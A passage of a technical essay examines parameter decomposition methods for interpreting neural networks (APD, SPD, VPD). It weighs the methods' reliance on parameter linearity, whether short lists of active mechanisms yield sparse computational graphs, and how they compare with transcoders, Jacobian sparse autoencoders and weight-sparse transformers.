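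They don't know how much robustness is enough, and suggest deciding by what people want to do with the decomposition. For example, someone might remove the pieces that are important only for biology to erase the model's knowledge of the subject. The rest of the model should then behave as before. A person choosing pieces by topic is very unlikely to pick a combination that exploits the noise on some unrelated input, and if they did, the damage would probably be limited to that input. A systematic fault, however, could spoil the edit on many inputs.

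On this view, the interfering circuits are slightly involved in the output, and leaving them out makes the description a little less faithful and much shorter. I think that is a reasonable trade, but the list is then an approximation, and how good it is depends on which removals one considers. Its length in bits is meaningful only when those removals are specified.

### Do mechanisms add up in weight space?

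All of this assumes what Braun and colleagues call parameter linearity, which means that the mechanisms add up to the weights and the unused ones can be removed in any combination, at least approximately. If a network doesn't store its mechanisms this way, this method can't recover them, however long the training.

The theoretical support comes from *Circuits in Superposition* (Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel, 2024), which sketches a way to compress many small networks into a large one. How many fit depends on the total number of weights, not the number of neurons. The construction satisfies parameter linearity almost by design, since it adds the small networks together in the large one's weights. According to Braun and colleagues, the removal test should then hold to within an error about as large as the noise from superposition.

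That noise can stay manageable. In a comment on *Circuits in Superposition*, a reader explains that each unwanted term is a random vector, so different terms are nearly at right angles and the length of their sum grows only with the square root of their number. This argument fails if an adversary chooses which terms to keep.

The theory has needed corrections since Braun and colleagues cited it. An August 2025 notice on the original post acknowledges mistakes in the mathematics that don't change the main conclusions much. *Circuits in Superposition 2* explains that the original calculation of how errors spread from layer to layer was wrong, and that these errors grow too much in networks with several layers. It presents a modified construction that fixes this.

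*Rotations in Superposition* tests the framework by setting a network's weights by hand, so that it performs many separate rotations of two-dimensional inputs. A comment under the post reports that the updated framework works when

$$T\left(\frac{d}{D}\right)^2 < 0.004,$$

where $T$ is the number of circuits, $d$ is the width of each and $D$ is the width of the large network. The left-hand side is roughly the number of weights in all the circuits divided by the number in the large network. For the circuits to need more neurons than the network has, $Td$ must exceed $D$. Both conditions can hold only if the network is more than 250 times as wide as a single circuit. As the comment notes, this leaves little room for superposition in networks small enough to run on a laptop.

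Trained networks may also arrange their circuits differently from the theoretical constructions. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies dense circuits in a toy model, points out that these constructions generally rely on sparse weights. Most weights are zero or negligible, which limits how much interference each neuron receives. If training produces dense weights instead, the guarantees don't automatically apply.

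The direct evidence for average removals is encouraging, even outside the toy models. In the language model, scaling down the unlisted pieces at random raises the loss from 2.71 to 2.84, a modest increase given that thousands of pieces change at once. The adversarial results are harder to interpret, because a poor decomposition would fail in the same way as a network whose mechanisms don't add up. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that better training could achieve much more robustness. Running VPD on a hand-built network like the one with rotations would help check this, because one could attack the true mechanisms with the same adversary and measure how much damage remains.

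## Does a short list of active mechanisms give a sparse computational graph?

A list that passes the removal test identifies the parts of a network that produced an output, but not how those parts worked together. A computational graph includes both. Its nodes are the parts, and its edges are the connections through which one part's result becomes another's input. A graph with 200 nodes is fairly easy to follow if each node depends on two others, but nearly impossible to follow if each depends on all the rest.

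### Parts without connections

Braun and colleagues use this distinction to argue against building circuits from sparse autoencoder features. Training makes the features rarely active but does nothing to make the connections between them sparse, so the features of one layer may interact densely with those of the next. A parameter component is already a transformation from one set of activations to another, so Braun and colleagues think of each one as a small circuit.

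That answers only part of the objection. A component contains the connections inside one mechanism, but a network uses many mechanisms one after another. The APD formula counts only how many mechanisms are active and their ranks, so the connections between them don't affect the number of bits.

Two consecutive matrices with no nonlinear function between them might each have four active rank-one pieces. A piece $u_i v_i^\top$ in the first matrix affects a piece $p_j q_j^\top$ in the second through the product $q_j \cdot u_i$. There are four connections if each $q_j$ overlaps with only one $u_i$, and 16 if each overlaps with all four. The message is 144 bits long in both cases, because it lists eight pieces at 18 bits each.

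These can even be two descriptions of the same network. Suppose the four vectors $u_i$ are independent and the second matrix has rank four and reads only from the space they span. One can then split the second matrix into four pieces that each respond to a single $u_i$, or into four pieces that each respond to all of them. If all the pieces are active on the same inputs, the penalties of SPD and VPD can't tell the two splits apart. The APD formula would go further and merge all eight pieces into one component, which removes the connections from the graph by hiding them inside a node. (So a penalty on connections alone wouldn't work either, because the undivided network has none.)

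In their paper on VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues say they ultimately want short descriptions of computational graphs. They call the description length of the parameters used on an input "merely a proxy measure" for the description length of the computation.

The bit count excludes the connections because a receiver who has the dictionary can calculate every product $q_j \cdot u_i$, and with the input can also run the rest of the network. Connections add to the message length only for a reader who can't or doesn't want to do that calculation, such as a person trying to understand the network.

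### How many connections could there be?

The language model that VPD decomposes has four layers, each with four attention matrices and two matrices in its MLP, the block of neurons that follows attention. These 24 matrices contain about 28 million of the model's 67 million weights. The rest are in the table that turns tokens into vectors and back, which VPD does not decompose. Bushnaq and colleagues start with 9,728 pieces per layer and count a piece as alive if its average causal importance is above one in a million.

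| Layer | Pieces available | Alive | Active at an average position |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| Fourth | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

The 205 active pieces are 2.1 per cent of those alive. Depending on which matrices they come from, they contain between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, roughly 1 to 3 per cent of the number in the 24 matrices. Naming them takes about 2,720 bits as a list and 1,440 as an unordered set. Keeping the dead pieces in the dictionary would raise each index from 13.3 bits to 15.2 with no benefit.

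The list is short, but running only the listed pieces loses some of the model's performance. The loss is then 2.94, which the original model had reached after 11.8 per cent of its training compute. With all the pieces switched on and only the leftover components missing, the loss is 2.72, which corresponds to 82.4 per cent. A difference of 0.22 in loss corresponds to so much compute because the last small improvements in a language model's loss take most of the training. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite 10 per cent for GPT-4 when a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features replaced a single layer, though such percentages also depend on how efficiently each model was trained.

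The 205 pieces form $205 \times 204 / 2 = 20{,}910$ pairs. This is a loose upper limit on the connections at one position in the text, because pieces of the same matrix don't feed each other. Based on the averages in the table, about 14,400 of the pairs join pieces in different layers. Many of those have no direct connection either. For example, a query piece affects later layers only by changing what its own layer attends to. But the count leaves out the connections that attention makes between positions.

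Transmitting a connection would mean naming one of 20,910 pairs, which takes about 14.4 bits, and giving its strength, which takes another 8. That is slightly more than a piece takes. If there were two connections for every piece, 410 in all, they would take about 9,200 bits, compared with 4,360 for the pieces themselves. If every pair were connected, no pair would need naming, but the strengths alone would take about 167,000 bits, even though VPD's penalty would be the same as with 410 connections.

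A short list of active mechanisms does limit connections indirectly, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the list's length. A list of 102 pieces has only 5,151 possible pairs. But VPD does not select for fewer connections between lists of the same length, and it would select a list one piece shorter even if that list had many more connections.

### Fewer parts than a transcoder?

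Bushnaq and colleagues compare VPD's sparsity with that of per-layer and cross-layer transcoders, which replace the MLPs but not the attention layers. They replace all four of the language model's MLPs at once and measure how much the loss rises for a given number of active parts.

It isn't obvious what to count as one part, because a cross-layer feature can write to several layers and VPD splits each MLP into two matrices with their own pieces. The comparison therefore uses three counts. The first is the number of active features per transcoder layer, or of active pieces per matrix. The second is the number of active parts used to reconstruct one MLP's output, including those in both of VPD's matrices and all the cross-layer features that write to that MLP. The third is the number of weights in all the active parts.

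The third count puts VPD at the greatest disadvantage per part. A per-layer transcoder feature has a read vector and a write vector of 768 numbers each, or 1,536 in all. A VPD piece in an MLP matrix has 3,840 numbers, as does a cross-layer feature that starts in the first layer and writes to all four MLPs.

Under all three counts, VPD's loss rises less than the transcoders' at any given sparsity. But VPD was trained to reproduce the network's output, which is what the test measures, while the transcoders in this comparison were trained to reproduce each layer's activations. The transcoders were also trained on only 500 million tokens of text, and VPD on roughly 26 times as many.

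To remove the first of these advantages, Bushnaq and colleagues trained new transcoders on the network's output in three ways. In the first two, all the MLPs are replaced at once, and each transcoder receives either the original network's activations ("clean" inputs) or activations that already contain the errors of the transcoders before it. In the third, only one MLP is replaced at a time. The table shows the rise in loss for per-layer transcoders trained in each way, and for VPD.

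| Method | Tested as trained | Tested differently |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5, on inputs with errors |
| Transcoders trained on inputs with errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2, on clean inputs |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99, with all four replaced |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 in all three tests | |

(The VPD numbers are higher than the rise of 0.23 for the whole model with only the listed pieces, so the two evaluations aren't directly comparable.)

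VPD no longer outperforms the transcoders when they are tested on the kind of inputs they were trained on. For example, transcoders with 16 active features per layer raise the loss by about 0.23 on clean inputs, compared with about 0.42 for VPD. But the transcoders do several times worse when tested on a different kind of input. Bushnaq and colleagues' explanation is that a transcoder trained on inputs with errors learns to correct the mistakes of earlier transcoders as well as to imitate its own MLP, and clean inputs contain no such mistakes. A VPD reconstruction can't compensate for earlier mistakes to the same extent, because it always consists of part of the original weights, run through the original neurons.

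That explanation is plausible, but VPD's stability also comes from its training, which covers all three situations by removing pieces from random subsets of the matrices. Each transcoder was trained in only one of them. A transcoder trained on a random mixture of the three would be a fairer comparison.

A more basic limitation of the comparison is that all three counts measure the size or number of the parts, not the connections between them, so a transcoder with more active features could still have the sparser graph.

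### Interactions at the neurons

The removal test might limit connections even though no penalty does. If an unlisted piece changed what a listed piece does at some neuron, and this affected the output, then scaling down the unlisted piece would also change the output, so it would have to be on the list. An average position has 205 listed and 9,767 unlisted pieces, so this lets us ignore about two million pairs of one listed and one unlisted piece.

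But the test keeps the listed pieces at full strength throughout, so they can still interact densely with each other. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the test keeps interactions simple in general, since many pieces could hardly be removable if many of them interacted. This reasoning works best for pairs of pieces that are often active separately, because when only one is active, the other has to be removable without disturbing it. The reasoning doesn't help with pieces that are nearly always active together.

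Another argument for a sparse graph doesn't depend on the decomposition method. Suppose the same MLP looks up which city the Eiffel Tower is in and also does arithmetic with the months of the year. If the two circuits interacted at the neurons, each could corrupt the other's answer, so training should have reduced that interaction. Pieces that belong to unrelated circuits should therefore interact little.

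To get a rough measurement, Bushnaq and colleagues looked at the matrix that feeds the neurons of each MLP. For two of its pieces, $c$ and $c'$, they define

$$I_{c,c'} = \frac{\sum_i |u_{i,c}|\,|u_{i,c'}|}{\sum_i u_{i,c}^2} \cdot \frac{\sum_x |g_c a_c|\,|g_{c'} a_{c'}|}{\sum_x (g_c a_c)^2},$$

where $i$ runs over neurons and $x$ over positions in the text, $u_{i,c}$ is the weight with which piece $c$ writes to neuron $i$, $a_c$ is its activation and $g_c$ its causal importance. The first fraction measures how far the two pieces write to the same neurons, and the second how far they are active at the same positions. A piece's interaction with itself is always 1.

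Suppose two pieces have equally large weights and share half of their neurons, so that the first fraction is 0.5. If they are equally strong when active, and the second is active on a tenth of the positions where the first is, then $I_{c,c'} = 0.05$. The measure isn't symmetric. With the same weights, if $c$ is active on 1 per cent of positions and $c'$ is active everywhere with ten times the strength, then $I_{c,c'} = 5$ while $I_{c',c} = 0.0005$. This asymmetry is appropriate because the strong piece can determine whether a neuron switches on for the weak one, while the weak piece has little effect on the strong one.

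In the first layer, most entries are much smaller than 1. Many of the large entries are between pieces that the clustering algorithm had grouped together, and many others involve a few pieces that interact with almost everything. The MLP in the second layer has particularly many interactions, which Bushnaq and colleagues take as a further sign that their decomposition of that layer is "somewhat pathological". That layer also has by far the fewest live pieces.

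This is encouraging for the first layer, but small entries can add up. A piece that has an interaction of 0.05 with each of 200 others has a total of 10, so the others together would contribute far more to its neurons than it does. The measure can also overstate interactions. When a neuron is well above its threshold, it adds up its inputs, so two pieces that write to it don't interfere with each other, but the formula still counts them as interacting. Bushnaq and colleagues call the measure crude and point out that it doesn't capture whether an interaction affects the output.

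### Attention scores as sums over pairs

For attention, some of the connections can be calculated exactly. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from an earlier one, and their product is a score that determines how much the head attends to that position. VPD splits the query matrix and the key matrix into pieces, so the combined matrix that produces the scores of head $h$ splits into pairs:

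$$W_{QK}^h = \sum_{c,c'} v_{Q,c}\,\big(u^h_{Q,c} \cdot u^h_{K,c'}\big)\,v_{K,c'}^\top .$$

The number in brackets is the strength of the connection between query piece $c$ and key piece $c'$. In this model it also depends on the distance between the two positions, because the model rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. Every attention score is the sum of the contributions of all pairs.

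The second attention layer has 15 live query pieces and 48 live key pieces, which gives 720 possible connections, each with its own strength in each of the six heads and at every distance. Bushnaq and colleagues found that most of the scores in this layer seem to involve at least one of the two near-constant pieces behind attention to the previous token. When they removed this pair's contribution, attention to recent tokens collapsed in every head where it had been strong or moderate. So the connections seem to run through a few hubs, much like the interactions at the neurons.

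A connection can also decide whether a part is on the list. The query piece that detects phrases such as "it is" has a large activation on most forms of "to be" and on similar verbs, but after "she" or "they" it usually has no causal importance. A query piece can affect the output only by changing attention, and after those words there is no matching key. The list therefore contains some indirect information about connections, because a query piece on the list must have matched a key somewhere, but it doesn't identify the key. In this case there are two candidates, one that is important on "it" and another that responds most strongly to "there", and their roles overlap.

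### Attribution graphs

For connections that pass through nonlinear functions, Bushnaq and colleagues fall back on gradients. The strength of the connection from piece $c$ to a later piece $c'$ is

$$\frac{\partial a_{c'}}{\partial a_c}\; a_c\, g_c ,$$

the slope of the target's activation with respect to the source's, multiplied by the source's activation and its causal importance. They block the gradient at all other pieces, so that the slope includes only the direct effect of $c$ on $c'$ and none of the routes through a third piece. If the slope is 0.5, the activation is 4 and the importance is 1, the connection has a strength of 2.

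Hundreds of pieces are active on most texts, so the list is first shortened to the pieces that matter for one prediction. The loss for this step depends on the number of pieces kept and the prediction they produce. Like VPD's training losses, it has no term for connections.

The graph for predicting "her" after "The princess lost" has 150 pieces, which could have up to 11,175 connections. Bushnaq and colleagues explain only the two strongest routes. One starts at "princess", passes through the first MLP, and carries the information that the word is female to "lost" through the last attention layer. The other starts at "lost" and raises the probability of an object pronoun through the third layer's MLP. Removing the last piece of the first route changes the network's top prediction to "his".

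The six-piece list that failed against the adversary contains almost exactly the pieces on these two routes, four in one chain and two in another. Its graph is nearly as sparse as possible, partly because the list leaves out the pieces that suppress rival predictions and everything those pieces connect to.

The same thing happened with the prediction of a closing angle bracket after "<u,v". Removing the second attention layer's output pieces from the full network lowers the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. Bushnaq and colleagues also removed those pieces from the graph of 158 pieces. When they ran only the remaining listed pieces, the probability stayed at about 1.000, as if the second attention layer didn't matter. When the adversary chose how far to scale down the unlisted pieces, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the result for the full network. How one treats unlisted pieces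 therefore affects which connections look important, even if the list stays the same.

This graph also contains connections that a list of parts would omit. The second attention layer moves information about the open bracket to the position of "v", and in the third layer that information helps activate a query specific to opening delimiters. If the two layers each retrieved the bracket information independently, the list of parts could be the same, but the algorithm would be different.

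Graphs for similar texts overlap, which makes them somewhat easier to understand together. The model predicts "his" after "The prince lost", and the graph for that prediction has 160 pieces. It shares 95 of the 150 pieces in the "princess" graph, at the same positions. Both graphs include the route from "lost", but only the "princess" graph includes the route that carries femaleness. When the "princess" text is run with just the six pieces of the short "prince" graph, the model predicts "his", so the male pronoun seems to be the default.

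Bushnaq and colleagues say that none of these are computational graphs. Nobody could calculate the model's output from one, because an edge gives only the strength of one activation's influence on another for one text, not the function that relates them. The strengths can also be badly wrong, because gradients are unreliable at saturated attention heads, as they are in APD.

A narrower question gives a smaller graph, and *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* also narrows the question before decomposing the network. Christensen and Smith used their version of SPD to find induction heads in a toy model. An induction head continues repeated patterns. If "B" followed "A" earlier in the text, it predicts "B" after the next "A". This depends on a connection between layers, since one layer has to record which token came before each position and a later one search for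 that record. Both methods can reduce the number of parts that someone has to study, but they have the same requirements as before, none of which concerns connections.

### Charging for connections directly

Two other approaches do penalise connections. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik and colleagues (2025) train two sparse autoencoders together, one on an MLP's input activations and one on its output activations. Each keeps only the $k$ strongest features at a position. One can reconstruct the MLP's input from the active input features, run the original MLP on it, and compute the active output features. The Jacobian of this process is a table of slopes that show how each input feature affects each output feature. Training pushes as many of these slopes as possible towards zero while keeping the reconstruction errors low.

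With $k = 32$ and dictionaries of 16,384 features, the full table would have 268 million entries, but at most $k^2 = 1{,}024$ of them can be non-zero at any one position, which makes the table practical to calculate during training. The number of active parts is fixed at 32 on each side, and the penalty applies only to the connections between them. In the example with four pieces on each side, this penalty would favour the split with four connections over the one with 16.

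The method lacks what parameter decomposition gets from the removal test and the sum requirement. The features don't have to add up to anything, so larger dictionaries can still split them. Training also chooses both dictionaries partly to make the table sparse, so a sparse table reflects the choice of features as well as the MLP. A slope describes only small changes around one input, a weakness it shares with the attribution graphs. Unlike a transcoder, though, the method keeps the original MLP in the calculation. A similar penalty on connections between listed pieces could perhaps be added to VPD, but none of its five losses does this.

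Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, change the network itself by training transformers with most of their weights forced to be zero. Each nonzero weight connects one activation to another, so this constraint limits how many connections the network can have.

In the two-part code, constraining the weights to be sparse restricts the hypothesis. With fewer non-zero weights, the sender needs fewer bits to specify their positions and values, and has to do so only once. APD's formula omits this part of the message and includes only the list of active mechanisms for a single input. The constraint doesn't apply to that list, but Gao and colleagues found that making the weights sparser also makes the activations sparser, so the list gets shorter too.

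For each of a set of simple tasks, they removed as much of the network as they could while it still performed the task. Their main result is that the remaining circuits were, on average, about 16 times smaller than those in dense networks with a similar loss. They could make a circuit as accurate as they wanted by including more connections. When they instead removed only the circuit, performance on the task fell sharply, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

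Bushnaq and colleagues would still want a stricter test. They expect any method that looks for small subnetworks without an adversary to miss parts that matter, and a test of necessity doesn't rule this out. The six-piece graph for "her" was sufficient by itself, and removing one of its pieces from the full network changed the prediction, yet the graph left out most of the computation. This example doesn't show whether a circuit in a weight-sparse transformer would still work if an adversary partially removed everything outside it, though a network with few connections gives the adversary fewer connections to exploit.

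This approach requires training a new network, and forcing most weights to zero makes that network worse at modeling language. The new network is easier to understand, but understanding it does not by itself explain an existing one. Gao and colleagues try to connect the two with "bridges", linear maps that translate between the activations of a dense network and those of a sparse one. They train the sparse network and the bridges together, so that a computation can switch between the two networks from layer to layer and still predict text well. If this works, a circuit in the sparse network can help explain the dense one, although the bridges then become part of the explanation.

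*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether individual weights have a meaning of their own in a weight-sparse model trained on code, in a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and in Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models pass the test, far larger than the fraction in the dense models, where the same weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each. The same test could be repeated on a dense model if someone found better coordinates for its weights, which parameter decomposition is meant to provide.
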